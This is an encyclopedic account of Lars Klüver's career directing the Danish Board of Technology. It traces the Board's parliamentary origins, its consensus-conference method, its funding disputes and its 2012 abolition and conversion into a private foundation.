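# Lars Klüver: career at the Danish Board of Technology and in European technology assessment

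## Education, entry into technology assessment and the institution he joined

Lars Klüver is a Danish biologist who for many years directed the Danish Board of Technology (Teknologirådet), an organisation in Copenhagen that studies how new technologies may affect people and society and advises politicians on them. He first led it as a public body with its own statute. Parliament abolished that body in 2012, and he then led the Board as a private foundation, where he is now a senior adviser. He also coordinated several European research projects. According to the Council of Europe's short biography *Lars Klüver*, he started World Wide Views, a method for consulting citizens in many countries on global policy.

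### Degree and first years

Klüver has an MSc in environmental biology and ecology, according to *Lars Klüver*, his staff profile at the Danish Board of Technology. The profile does not name his university, his year of graduation or any employer before he became director. The Council of Europe biography does not mention the degree.

According to the note for the 15 January 2020 episode of the podcast Facilitating Public Deliberation, Klüver had been designing and convening public deliberations for more than 30 years, which means his career began by the start of 1990 at the latest. His Council of Europe biography also credits him with more than 30 years in technology assessment and related fields, but it is undated, so it can't be used to work out when he started.

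The programme note gives only a round number, which is weak evidence, and it dates his entry into the field rather than into a particular job. Around 1990 a Dane could work in technology assessment in several places. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012), which compares the organisations that advise European parliaments on technology, quotes Ida-Elisabeth Andersen, a senior project manager at the Board. She remembered the early 1990s as a boom, with money from the state and from foundations, and with trade unions and universities active alongside the Board.

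The organisation's English name is also ambiguous. Until 1995 the organisation was a temporary body with a different Danish name, Teknologinævnet, but both bodies were called the Danish Board of Technology in English, so a statement that someone worked there can refer to either.

Klüver cannot have joined before January 1986, when the temporary board was created. He was director of its successor by June 2004, when he used that title in *Societal Interaction in Sci/Tech Policy Analysis* (Klüver 2004), the slides for a talk in Japan. Ganzevles and van Est cite a 1995 publication of his in their account of Danish democratic traditions, so he was writing on the subject by the year the permanent body replaced the temporary one. This evidence best fits his having joined during the temporary board's years, but that is an inference. His first role is equally uncertain. The staff profile credits him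 with leading projects on biotechnology, energy and climate, information technology, health, agriculture and the environment, and some of that work may predate his time as director.

### Technology assessment and its two Danish forms

Technology assessment is the study of what a technology may do to people, society and the environment, made to inform public decisions. It does not cover whether the technology works, and the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment (EPTA) network explicitly excludes that question from the Danish organisation's task, which is to clarify opportunities, effects, dilemmas and conflicts. An assessment can end in a recommendation, but it can also set out where people agree, where they disagree and what the options are.

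A technology assessment of animal cloning examines whether people want cloned animals at all, for which purposes and on what conditions, rather than whether a cloned calf will live, which a laboratory can determine. The Board took up the topic in November 2003 with what it called an interview meeting, a format that Klüver described in his 2004 slides. Between 25 and 50 people met for half a day. They heard an introduction to the topic, talked with experts and filled in a questionnaire, and then interviewers spoke with them about their views in groups of six to eight. The format was meant for cases where an opinion poll or a focus group would not do because the organisers wanted informed answers and the reasons behind them.

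That meeting was an example of participatory technology assessment, in which citizens, users or interest groups take part in the assessment. The participants need not be lay people. For a project on sustainable hunting in Greenland, the Board used a method called future search, which brings together all the parties to a deadlocked problem for three days to agree on the present situation, then on a vision, then on a plan of action. According to Klüver's slides, the project resulted in education plans, rules on the use of weapons and an independent council on the sustainable use of nature.

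Parliamentary technology assessment is done for a parliament or in close contact with one. Its best-known model was the Office of Technology Assessment, which served the United States Congress from 1972 to 1995. Ganzevles and van Est describe such organisations as knowledge brokers between parliament, government, science and society, and found that even those housed inside a parliament had to maintain their credibility outside it. Parliamentary assessment overlaps with assessment that involves citizens, since a parliament can receive the conclusions of a citizens' meeting, and Denmark specialised in combining the two.

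In 2004 Klüver argued for participatory technology assessment by dividing policy analysis into three jobs. The first is to establish what is known, which requires experts and users. The second is to bring out the norms and values at stake, which requires citizens and interest groups. The third is to find a solution that people will accept as legitimate, which requires decision-makers, networks, citizens and a transparent procedure. On this view, even a good panel of experts can do only the first job. He acknowledged that the approach depends on a political culture of open democracy, a budget for public events, staff who can manage a process, and an institution that all sides trust as an independent third party. Denmark had several of these before it had a technology board.

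### The temporary board of 1986

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Danes argued over nuclear power, biotechnology and computers in the workplace. Ganzevles and van Est describe strikes against new production technology, a social movement against nuclear power, and a labour-market agreement that gave workers a say in how new technology was introduced. Universities were already doing technology assessments, mostly for industry and the trade unions.

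Biotechnology was another source of pressure. Horst (2010) recounts in *Collective Closure* that Danish policy makers and opinion leaders at the start of the 1980s widely held that reproductive biotechnology needed a thorough public debate. Their calls for one led to the technology board in 1986 and the Council of Ethics in 1987, both with a legal duty to stimulate public debate. Horst, a sociologist of science, sorted 104 opinion pieces published in four Danish newspapers between 1997 and 2001 by the idea of social order behind each argument. Nearly all favoured public debate, but they expected different things from it, and she concludes that it will never settle controversies of this kind. Her evidence comes from a decade after the founding, so it bears on whether debate can do what its supporters hoped, but not on the founders' motives.

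In Parliament, the initiative came from the opposition. Steen Gade, then an MP for the Socialist People's Party, said in an interview for *TA Practices in Europe* that the Conservative-Liberal minority government had left some room for opposition proposals, and that he, Ritt Bjerregaard of the Social Democrats and Lone Dybkjær of the Social Liberals used it. All three admired the American office and followed similar plans in the Netherlands. Gade recalled that Bjerregaard met considerable resistance in the trade unions and that industry was sceptical.

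The Social Democrats' first plan was rather different from the eventual board. Their motion of 18 January 1985, published in the official parliamentary record, Folketingstidende, as *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om teknologivurdering*, called for a council of 15 under a ministry, with a minister appointing all the members. According to the same record, the industry minister, Stetter, told Parliament that he very much favoured the main aim. He added that the research councils, the large labour-market organisations and an older industrial advisory council (also called teknologirådet) had already taken up the task, and that trials had followed a 1980 report.

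By the end of May there had been three proposals in one session. At the second reading, the Social Democrat Korneliusen said that his party had invited the other supporters to combine them, and that the result was the bill Dybkjær and others had introduced on 6 February (Folketingstidende, 1985). The bill would provide a central body for technology assessment, comprehensive assessments, and information for both the parties and the public on the benefits and drawbacks of new technology.

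Parliament passed it as Act No. 272 of 6 June 1985, and the board's first three-year term ran from 1 January 1986, which is why sources date the institution to either year. Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om et teknologinævn* (1988), a later amending bill, reproduces the rules on membership:

| Who chose the members | Seats |
|---|---|
| A parliamentary committee set up under the Act | 4 |
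| The six research councils, jointly | 3 |
| The council for popular adult education | 2 |
| The trade union confederation | 1 |
| The confederation of salaried employees and civil servants | 1 |
| The employers' confederation | 1 |
| Counties and municipalities, jointly | 1 |
| The older industrial advisory council | 1 |
| The Consumer Council | 1 |

Parliament exercised its influence over the board through a nine-member committee, while a small secretariat did the work. The chair had to be one of the committee's four board members. No sitting member of Parliament, a county council or a municipal council could join the board.

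According to EPTA, people expected three things of the new institution. It was to spread knowledge about technology and its effects to raise the level of public debate. It was to support Parliament with visions, assessments and ideas for political action. It was also to build on the action research of the late 1970s and early 1980s, a kind of social science in which researchers work with the people affected and try to change a situation while they study it. The first two expectations correspond to the twofold task in the 1985 law and had different supporters. According to Ganzevles and van Est, the Social Democrats and the trade unions wanted an expert body directed by Parliament as a counterweight to the government's own administration, while the Social Liberals cared more about public debate, in the Danish tradition of popular enlightenment that goes back to the nineteenth century.

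Klüver, interviewed for the same study as director a quarter of a century later, emphasised public participation. He said that in Denmark "everybody in society has a right to contribute to this discussion", and described a "360 degrees approach" in which everyone counts as some kind of expert. This is a director's view of the founding, and it says little about the wish for a parliamentary counterweight.

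The temporary board soon had to defend its existence. The Act called for a revision bill in the parliamentary year 1988–89, and early in 1988 the government asked to postpone it. The Conservatives objected, although they were in the government. According to Folketingstidende, their spokesman, Fischer, argued that the state should stop paying and that any organisation wanting more technology assessment could take it over. An election came before Parliament had finished with the bill. In October the education and research minister, Bertel Haarder, tried again, arguing that late appointments had left too little experience to judge the board by. A further year would cost about 4.6 million kroner.

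Weeks later, four members of the Progress Party, which opposed such public spending, proposed repealing the law on the Board in Folketingstidende's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om et teknologinævn* (1988). Haarder gave the Board a lukewarm defence on 2 December, reported in Folketingstidende (1988). He said one could either abolish a body one did not find ideal or try to improve it. The three governing parties had agreed in the spring to improve this one, and as minister he had to keep to the agreement. He did see a chance of getting something better out of it, perhaps even something good.

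### The permanent body of 1995

A series of temporary laws kept the board going until an evaluation in 1993 led to a new statute. The research minister, Frank Jensen, introduced the bill in December 1994. Folketingstidende's *Første behandling af lovforslag nr. L 105* (1995) records the reasons the Social Democrat Poul Andersen gave for it at the first reading on 19 January 1995. He said that the board had met a real need by informing people and starting debates, and that its consensus conferences, at which lay citizens question experts and write a joint statement, had been a success. He faulted the board's structure, in which a nine-member committee steered it too closely. The new body would be self-governing, and the committee would be abolished.

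Ganzevles and van Est add a constitutional reason. The Danish Constitution separates legislative from executive power, so Parliament should not have institutions attached directly to it, and the new body therefore came under the research ministry for funding and administration. The two explanations are compatible. The Socialist People's Party would have preferred a body that in practice stayed under Parliament, according to the committee report in Folketingstidende, but it voted for the bill once the committee had clarified how the new board could work with parliamentary committees. The Progress Party again opposed public funding.

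Under Act No. 375 of 14 June 1995, the permanent Teknologirådet replaced Teknologinævnet on 31 July. According to a later bill in Folketinget, the Danish Parliament, its purposes were to follow technological development, study the possibilities and consequences of technology for society and the individual citizen, organise independent technology assessment, and communicate the results to Parliament, other political decision-makers and the public. The 1995 act also added an explicit duty to advise Parliament and the government.

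The Board's formal ties to Parliament therefore loosened just as it was meant to work more closely with Parliament. In a November 2011 history of itself, the Board described its temporary predecessor as strong on public debate but fairly weak in serving politicians (Teknologirådet, 2011). It also recalled that those who prepared the 1995 law wanted more attention to Parliament and the government and less to general public education. The Board was arguing for more money and a larger role when it published this account, but the account is consistent with the added duty to advise.

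A governing board of a chair and ten members now decided strategy. The research minister chose the chair and three of the members, and organisations from industry, labour, local government, adult education and research nominated the others. A board of representatives with up to 50 members discussed current issues and proposed projects. The secretariat, which Klüver came to head, carried out the projects. It had grown from five people to thirteen in the temporary board's ten years.

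## Directing the public board until 2011

### The post under the 1995 Act

Under section 7 of the 1995 Act, the Board's chair hired the head of secretariat (sekretariatschef), Klüver's post, called director in English, to run the office that served the governing board and the board of representatives. The text appears in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill to repeal the Act, but the bill's explanatory notes describe the governing board as the employer. Heierbacher, in *The Danish Board of Technology*, an undated case study from about 2002, also attributes the appointment to the governing board, so the chair probably did not act alone.

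Others held most of the formal power. The governing board chose the Board's tasks, set its priorities and administered the grant. Parliament and the government could propose topics but not impose them. The research minister supervised the Board, the national audit office checked its accounts, and either could demand any information at any time. The Board had to report to Parliament and the public once a year. It could choose its own methods, but the Act favoured those that brought members of the public directly into the assessment, whatever Klüver's own view of participation.

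Members of the governing board served for three years and could be reappointed once, while the Act set no term for the director, who headed the secretariat. Klüver was already director in June 2004 and still held the post when he signed Teknologirådet's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag* (2011), the Board's reply to the plan to abolish it, below the names of the chair, Annette Toft, and the vice-chair, Hanne Severinsen. The reply is dated 2 January 2011, evidently a slip for 2012, since the plan dates from November 2011. By then he had been director for longer than two full board terms.

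In his 2004 slides, Klüver counted the equivalent of 14 staff posts, including his own. Seven were for project managers. Five to ten students and consultants worked on temporary contracts.

### From a call for ideas to a work plan

Every year the Board asked its representatives, Parliament, the government, organisations and private individuals for ideas. For the 2002 programme it received 172. Heierbacher, who interviewed the project manager Ida-Elisabeth Andersen, reports that the governing board then picked 20 suggestions. The staff found out who was already working on each topic and whether the Board's methods would add anything, and wrote a two-page paper on each. The governing board used these papers to choose six or seven projects. The staff then drew up a full plan for each project, with a method, target groups, expected effect, timetable and budget, and the governing board had to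 approve each plan.

The governing board thus made the final decision, but after the first selection it worked from papers that the secretariat had written. A director could have considerable influence at that stage. How far Klüver used it is unknown.

One of the Board's projects for 2002 was about how to assign a value to the environment. The Ministry of Finance had recently published a report on the costs and benefits of environmental policy, and according to the project description, putting a price on nature raised serious problems of method. In May 2003 the Board held a consensus conference on environmental economics as a policy tool, very likely as part of the same project, since the subject was the same.

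The last stage was delivery to politicians. The Board sent reports to members of Parliament, tried to arrange meetings with the relevant committees and published a newsletter for Parliament. It also relied on the press, because politicians who had no time for a report might still read about it in a newspaper.

### The consensus conference, step by step

The method began in the United States, where panels of experts met from 1977 onwards to assess medical technologies. Hendriks recounts in *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (2005) that the Danes rebuilt the format around lay citizens. They wanted to help policy-makers understand the social setting of a new technology and to stimulate an informed public debate.

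newDemocracy's *Episode 4* (2020), the web page for a podcast interview with Klüver, lists him as project manager of the first consensus conference at which a citizen panel advised the Danish Parliament. The Board's list of consensus conferences, copied in the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Consensus Conference*, starts in 1987 with one on gene technology in industry and agriculture. If both are right, Klüver was working for the temporary board by its second year, earlier than anything else in the record places him there. The podcast page also calls the consensus conference "his" method, but the Board's description of it as something "we developed" is the safer account.

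A suitable topic had to be of current social relevance, need expert knowledge, have clear limits and raise questions on which attitudes were still unsettled. To find a panel, the Board wrote to, for example, 1,000 randomly selected people over 18. From those who wanted to take part, it chose about 14 people, with as wide a mix as possible of age, sex, education, occupation and home area. The panel was not a random sample, because people volunteered and the organisers then chose among them.

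According to Blok's *Experts on public trial* (2007), a planning committee of six to eight specialists oversaw the project's balance. It approved the introductory material, often written by a science journalist, and drew up a list of possible experts. The panel members spent two preparatory weekends getting to know one another, writing the questions that would structure the conference and choosing experts from the committee's list.

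The conference itself normally took three days. On the first, 12 to 15 experts gave talks answering the panel's questions. The next morning the panel asked individual experts for clarification, and the audience could also ask questions. The experts and the audience then had the rest of the day off while the panel wrote its document. The panel had a first draft by late evening, which smaller groups refined, and it tried to find wording that everyone could accept. Perko (2025), in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, distinguishes this kind of consensus from a majority vote or a negotiated deal. On the last day the panel presented its document. The experts could correct factual errors but could not change the opinions, and the Board sent the result to members of Parliament together with the experts' papers.

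The Board held 22 of these conferences between 1987 and 2002, 14 of them by the end of 1995. By the 2000s, project managers ran them. Teknologirådet's *Trafik og kørselsafgifter*, the report of a 2001 conference on road pricing held in the parliament building, names Anne Funch Rohmann as project leader. A staff coordinator was responsible for the May 2003 conference.

### Environmental economics before a lay panel

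The sociologist Anders Blok sat in the audience at the 2003 conference, analysed its documents and interviewed the coordinator. He wanted to know how experts' authority shapes what a lay panel concludes.

Politics had shaped the subject before the panel met. The centre-right government that took office in 2001 promised "more environment for the money", and its policy paper *Grøn markedsøkonomi* (2003), published a month before the conference, made this its goal. In 2002 the government had created an Institute for Environmental Assessment, which relied largely on cost–benefit analysis. Its director was Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician already controversial for his criticism of environmentalists. Lomborg was not at the conference, but one of the natural scientists there alluded to his political views.

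The Board did not want a debate for or against environmental economics, so it asked about the strengths and weaknesses of the tools. Its information material started from the premise that such analysis would gain influence. Blok does not accuse the Board of bias, but he thinks this premise made outright rejection look unrealistic and helps explain why the panel ended with a "yes, but".

The choice of experts also mattered. Nine of the 19 were economists, seven of them specialists in environmental economics. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, an environmental sociologist and people from the Council of Ethics and a nature conservation organisation. Nobody represented the rival school of ecological economics, although Denmark had several ecological economists. Blok concedes that it is impossible to know whether the panel would have judged differently with one of them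 on it.

The sharpest exchange concerned the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces future costs and benefits to express them in today's money. At 5 per cent, damage worth 100 kroner in fifty years counts for about 9 kroner now. The environmental sociologist proposed a rate of zero, which would count the full 100. She knew this would wreck the economists' calculations, and her proposal drew them into an argument that showed how much they disagreed among themselves. The panel gave that disagreement a prominent place in its final document. It also repeated, almost word for word, her objections that the method treats people as consumers rather than citizens and pushes aside values that have no price.

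A natural scientist had a similar effect. The economists had mostly treated uncertainty as a shortage of data, which several blamed on natural science. He spoke instead about what nobody yet knows to look for and the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full proof should not delay protection against serious harm. The panel took up this principle as well.

The panel accepted environmental economics as "a useful practical tool" on the condition that analysts state their uncertainties openly and let other disciplines help design and check the work. Its other conditions were that politicians set the goals of environmental policy and that economists not be left to settle the ethical questions.

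Blok attributes the outcome to credibility. The two experts who influenced the panel most could discuss the technicalities and the values together, whereas he judged the representatives of ethics and nature conservation easy to dismiss as vague. The economists lost credibility because they did not reflect on their own value commitments. The coordinator told him that panel members "lost some respect" for the economists, who seemed unable to listen. Some of the economists later complained that the citizens would not listen.

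Blok has good evidence of what the experts said and what the panel wrote, but weaker evidence of the link between them. He had no access to the panel's discussions, so he inferred from the final text which experts it had trusted. The near-verbatim borrowings make the sociologist's influence hard to doubt, but the panel's general scepticism could equally have come from the quarrel over Lomborg, which Blok thinks probably contributed.

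The parliamentary group on environmental policy never discussed the panel's statement. The coordinator called this disappointing and untypical. Blok suggests that the government had already committed itself to environmental economics. He recommends that organisers keep the initial framing open, look for experts with both technical and ethical competence, and let participants challenge the division between facts and values. He adds that the Board could not get politicians to act on what citizens say on its own.

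### Klüver on the method

Klüver had argued more warmly for lay panels in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (Klüver 1998), which discussed a November 1992 conference on the use of biotechnology in animals. He argued that lay people are open-minded, responsible and pragmatic when they can make up their minds on their own premises. He wrote that they do as good a job as an ethicist and have "large political credibility", which no single academic can have. The 2003 panel's discriminating judgement on a difficult subject supports his claim about the quality of lay people's work, but whatever political credibility the panel had did not get its statement onto the parliamentary group's agenda.

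In 1995 Klüver also contributed an account of the Board's consensus conferences to a book on the use of such conferences in Europe, and he wrote a report on the Board's biotechnology assessments from 1987 to 1995. He and Simon Joss, a researcher who studied the Danish conferences, wrote the Danish national report in *Assessing debate and participative technology assessment* (2001). He contributed to *Parliaments and Technology*, a comparison of parliamentary technology assessment in five countries and the European Parliament.

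Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*, compared public exercises on agricultural biotechnology in several European countries, including the 1987 Danish conference that Klüver ran. He concluded that the organisers generally assumed that the technology was progress and steered deeper disagreements into questions of how to regulate it. Citizens could then hold governments to account for their safety rules, but hardly for the decision to pursue the technology. Levidow relied on other people's accounts for most of his cases and had not read the original Danish report, so his argument is stronger as a comparison between countries than as a judgement of the 1987 conference.

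By 2004 Klüver was presenting the consensus conference as one tool among many. He stated in his slides that no tool was universal and that the choice depended on whether one was looking for knowledge, norms or solutions, on who needed to talk to whom, and on how far the technology and the political debate had come. The Board's programme for that year fits this view, because it included no consensus conference. An expert group studied privacy in information technology, a citizens' jury considered genetically modified organisms that produce chemicals, and a "future panel" dealt with energy scenarios. In 2020 Klüver was still wary of recommending any single method, according to newDemocracy.

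### The grant and the outside money

Parliament set the Board's grant each year in the Finance Act. In 2011 it was about 10.4 million kroner, which Teknologirådet described as nominally the same as in 1995, mostly because of a large cut in 2001. Parliament's own figure for 2011 is 10.5 million. Heierbacher reports about 13 million, divided equally between administration, technology assessment and public education, which is probably the grant before the cut. Klüver put the grant at 10 million in 2004. With inflation of 2 per cent a year, 10.4 million kroner in 2011 would have bought what about 7.6 million bought in 1995.

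After the cut, the Board sought other income. It wanted to do more work with the same administration, to reach the municipal, regional and international levels, and to keep a secretariat large enough to be a lively professional environment. According to EPTA, the money came mainly from municipalities, regions, government agencies, the European Commission and the European Parliament.

In its reply to the plan to abolish it, the Board argued that closing it would cost Denmark income as well as save the grant. It reported that 70 per cent of its applications for EU funding succeeded and that it had signed EU contracts worth 13 million kroner in 2011. The success rate is hard to judge without the number of applications. The contract total exceeds a year's grant, but research contracts usually run for several years, so the Board did not necessarily earn more from the EU in 2011 than it received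 from Parliament.

Outside money also changed who decided what the Board worked on. The grant let the governing board start projects without influence from interested parties, whereas projects funded from outside followed what the paying partners wanted. The Board had internal rules for accepting such work and kept the governing board informed about every project. In the reply Klüver signed, the Board argued that its independence rested on its legal structure and on public funding.

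### Claims of influence

Only one study systematically asked Danish politicians what the conferences did for them. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed members of Parliament by post, interviewed some in depth and commissioned a poll of the public. He concluded that participation should help representative institutions to work, not replace them. Heierbacher cites an unnamed European study, probably Joss's, in which three-quarters of the members knew of consensus conferences and about half of those had attended one. Only 13 per cent of those who knew the method thought that it sometimes led to parliamentary debates or initiatives, or about one in ten of all members surveyed.

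She gives some practical reasons. Reports often reached Parliament years before an issue came up, or a few months after the decision. Members seldom asked for studies or came to meetings about them. Public hearings, which the Board could arrange at one or two months' notice, suited them better. However, EPTA's 2013 country report describes a marked drop in requests for hearings over the previous five years and links it to the division of Danish politics into two blocs, which left less room for independent assessments.

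The best-documented claim of influence concerns tests on job applicants. According to Heierbacher, a consensus conference revealed strong opposition to compulsory blood tests, and Parliament discussed the matter and passed a ban in 1992, "partly due" to the conference. Heierbacher's account ultimately comes from the Board, whose own description refers instead to a ban on gene testing for employment and insurance.

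Teknologirådet made larger claims in its reply to the abolition plan. It wrote that its energy analyses had given early warning of much higher oil prices and led to political action, that its reports on public IT systems had brought better control and large savings, and that its work on chemicals had led to REACH, the EU's law on the registration and safety of chemicals. It cited no evidence for these claims, and they remain untested.

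The Board worked in these fields at times that make a contribution possible. It held a consensus conference on chemicals in food and the environment in 1995, and its 2003 programme included oil depletion and the vulnerability of IT infrastructure. But showing that the chemicals work led to REACH would require tracing its influence from the Board to the EU's negotiations, and a ministry or an auditor would have to attribute any IT savings to the reports.

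Policy effect may also be too narrow a test. In *Partizipative Verfahren der Technikfolgen-Abschätzung und parlamentarische Politikberatung*, a study for the German Parliament, Hennen, Petermann and Scherz (2004) argue that nobody should expect politicians to turn a citizens' statement directly into policy. They see its use as connecting politics with the public, which requires visible backing from a parliament or government. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, likewise object to judging such exercises only by their policy impact, and study the Danish search for consensus as part of national identity. But the Board defended itself by citing laws and savings, so it is fair to ask for evidence of them.

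None of these claims can be credited to Klüver personally. His staff profile at the Danish Board of Technology lists the fields in which he led projects but does not name the projects. The only domestic assessment the record links to him by name is the 1987 gene technology conference, which he ran as a project manager under the temporary board.

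## Abolition of the public board and the change to a foundation

### From the party agreement to the Act

On 15 November 2011 the Danish government and the other parties in Parliament agreed on how to divide the 2012 research reserve, a pool of public money for research. According to the bill in Parliament, they raised the reserve by 300 million kroner to 986 million and paid for part of the increase by ending the Board's grant, which saved about 10 million kroner a year.

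After the agreement, the Board continued to exist under the 1995 Act until Parliament repealed the Act in June 2012. Some accounts wrongly date the legal abolition to November 2011.

The ministry sent out a draft bill on 23 November and invited comments until 2 January 2012. The governing board tried to bypass the ministry. *Henvendelser til Folketinget vedr. nedlæggelse af Teknologirådet* (Frandsen, 2012), a note by the secretary of the parliamentary committee on research, records that the board asked to meet Parliament's Presidium, which consists of the Speaker and deputy speakers. The board was told it could join the ordinary political process once the minister had introduced the bill.

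Morten Østergaard, the research minister, introduced L 79, the bill to repeal the Act on the Board of Technology, on 1 February 2012, and the first reading followed on 9 February. The committee recommended passing it unchanged on 17 April, in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012). Parliament passed it on 22 May, according to a letter that the new foundation, Fonden Teknologirådet (2012), sent the committee three days later. The Queen signed Folketinget's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), Act No. 559, on 18 June. The official gazette published it on 19 June, and it took effect the next day.

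### The Board's case and Klüver's part in it

The Board protested at once in a letter of 16 November, listed in Folketinget (2012). It called the news shocking, given what Danish society got for 10 million kroner. It hoped for talks on continuing the work in some form and asked whether Parliament might attach the Board more closely to itself.

On 2 December, Klüver emailed the members of the governing board and the board of representatives to tell them how to answer the consultation (*Høring om Teknologirådets nedlæggelse og artikel i Nature*, 2011). He pointed out that anyone could reply, including people abroad and organisations not on the ministry's list, and offered the secretariat's help. He also linked to a *Nature* editorial that criticised the closure.

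In the email, Klüver passed on three arguments that the chair and vice-chair had already made and that might inspire a reply. They held that no one else was ready to take over the Board's role as go-between, that an evaluation should come before any decision to close it, and that closure made no economic sense because the grant attracted research money from elsewhere. Klüver was organising support for the Board, but he did not give his own opinion on any of these points in the email.

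The same caution applies to the consultation reply of 2 January, which Teknologirådet submitted in the name of the governing board. Klüver's initials are in the file reference, which suggests that he handled the matter and perhaps drafted the text.

In the reply, the Board argued that ideological and commercial think tanks had come to dominate political advice in Denmark. It said its own independence made it neutral ground where opposing parties could meet. It also expected its staff's skills to disappear if they scattered, and to take many years to rebuild. Researchers had given it free expertise that would otherwise have been expensive. It agreed that more money should be found for research, but thought closing the Board to provide it was self-defeating, because more research called for more work on how society could use the results. It also counted the loss of EU income as part of the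 cost of closure.

The Board then looked for a way around the agreement. It argued that the parties had dealt only with its grant, so Parliament could leave the 1995 Act in force, fund the Board through 2012 with the 4.5 million kroner set aside for winding it up, and find a new grant for 2013. The Board could use the year for an international evaluation. It had already asked the ministry's research agency for one in both 2010 and 2011, arguing that its legal basis was 15 years old. It expected the evaluation to be favourable but also to recommend changes. In its own review in 2011, the Board had called for more visibility, longer programmes on large social problems and more international work.

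The explanatory notes to L 79 mention only the end of the grant, while the ministry wrote in March 2012 that the parties had agreed to abolish the Board, so the meaning of the agreement was arguable. The ambiguity made little practical difference, because every party that could have provided a new grant had just voted to remove the old one. The Board seems to have known this, since it asked Parliament to close it immediately if the decision was firm, rather than let the matter drag on.

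### The minister's answer and the consultation

*Kommenteret høringsoversigt til forslag om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the consultation summary by Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, contains Østergaard's replies to the objections. He called the Board's competence undisputed and described the closure as a political choice about money. He accepted that the Board brought in EU funds but said that they could not cover its running costs, partly because the EU usually requires the recipient to pay a share. He also wanted others, including private organisations, to be able to take on the work and apply for the same funds. He added that an evaluation would not produce more money for research.

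The last answer follows from the first, because a test of the Board's quality could not reverse the decision if nobody doubted its work. But the minister did not compare what the Board did with 10 million kroner to what the same sum would achieve in research, a comparison most respondents asked for in some form.

The ministry received 106 replies by the deadline, 98 of them with substantive comments, and five more afterwards. Most were negative. The majority challenged the economic reasoning, about half mentioned the Board's contribution to democracy, and many wanted an international evaluation first. Foreign respondents were puzzled that Denmark was closing the Board while other countries were copying it. Dansk Folkeoplysnings Samråd (2011), the adult education council, wrote that the news had surprised it very much. CO-industri, which represents trade unions in manufacturing, welcomed the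 bill because it secured the research reserve.

Two members of Parliament later counted all 111 replies, in a note attached to Folketinget's *Beretning om Fonden Teknologirådet* (2014). They found one in favour of closure and 100 in favour of continuing the Board's tasks, about half of them from abroad.

These numbers reflect both what people thought of the Board and how well its supporters mobilised. Klüver had encouraged the representatives to write, several respondents were the Board's project partners, and the adult education council had the right to nominate a member of the governing board. Still, if the Board had made enemies in its 25 years, more than one of them might have been expected to respond critically.

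The replies did not save the grant, but they influenced the change to a foundation. In *Svar på L 79*, Østergaard called a foundation a good model that took account of the uses respondents had named for the Board's skills.

### Founding the Foundation

The idea of a foundation came from the Board, though it is not known who there thought of it. Østergaard (2012), in *Svar på L 79*, dated the idea to mid-January, about two weeks after the Board had complained that it saw hardly any sign of work towards a continuation. The Board proposed a corporate foundation (erhvervsdrivende fond), which in Denmark supports itself through commercial activity and has no owners who could take money out. In this case, the foundation must spend any surplus on a public purpose.

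The Board could not convert itself directly into a foundation because it had no legal authority to create one and, under the 1995 Act, the state would inherit the Board's rights and obligations if it closed. Østergaard (2012) explained the solution to the committee on 26 March. Parliament's Finance Committee would first authorise the Board to set up the foundation and pay in the legal minimum of 300,000 kroner. When the repeal took effect, the ministry would take over the Board's assets and liabilities and then transfer them to the foundation. The foundation had to exist before the Board closed because the Board was to be its founder, and Østergaard also wanted the work to continue without a break.

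The foundation's budget is in *Aktstykke nr. 65* (2012), the request to the Finance Committee from Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser. The Board's management expected a deficit of about 1 million kroner for the rest of 2012 and 2 million in 2013, then a surplus of 1.2 million in 2014. The auditor refused to sign the required valuation unless someone covered the first two years' losses in advance, because otherwise the foundation would not survive them. The ministry therefore asked for up to 3 million kroner on top of the 4.5 million for winding up the Board. The foundation received 2.5 million for its expected losses and the 4.5 million, much of which went on obligations left over from the closure. Østergaard calculated that closing the Board completely would cost about 1 million kroner more.

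On 23 May, the day after the vote, the research agency, the Board and the Foundation signed the transfer agreements. The agreements took effect with the Act on 20 June, which EPTA gives as the date the Foundation was established. But in December, Klüver told the committee that the Foundation was technically still "under formation" because the authorities had not yet registered it.

The staff had already received notice when the Foundation took them over in June, but nearly all of them stayed. The two members of Parliament counted 16 permanent employees, including Klüver and ten researchers and project managers.

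Klüver also moved to the Foundation, and his part in the change is better documented than most of his career. The draft statutes that the ministry sent to the Finance Committee named him as the first director and left his terms of employment to the governing board. He signed the Foundation's letter of 25 May as director, almost four weeks before it took over the Board's work, together with Annette Toft, who continued as chair, and Hanne Severinsen. In December he sent out the invitations to nominate representatives and dealt with Parliament over the statutes. He was closely involved in setting up the Foundation, but the Board was its legal founder, and the governing board, the ministry and Parliament made the formal decisions.

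### Income and independence

The Foundation had to sell its work, and it expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner a year, according to EPTA's March 2013 report. Public bodies had already paid for projects, and the Foundation hoped that charitable foundations, Parliament, and groups of organisations sharing the cost of a project would also do so. It also planned to use its methods on problems in which technology played a smaller part.

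The results allow a rough test of the dispute over EU money. The public Board had a turnover of a little more than 20 million kroner a year, of which 10.5 million came from the state, so it earned about 10 million elsewhere. The Foundation's turnover by the end of 2013 was 9.5 million, mostly from EU projects. The outside income had therefore more or less survived, contrary to the Board's warning, although several million kroner of public money helped during the transition. But the Foundation needed about 12 million to break even, so Østergaard was right that outside income alone did not cover the costs.

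His optimism about the market was less well founded. In Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Svar på L 79* (2012), he inferred from the consultation replies that the Foundation should have a good chance against its competitors. The replies expressed esteem, but few of their writers were offering to pay. After a thorough search and several applications, the Foundation found only one or two Danish charitable foundations whose aims and practice matched its own.

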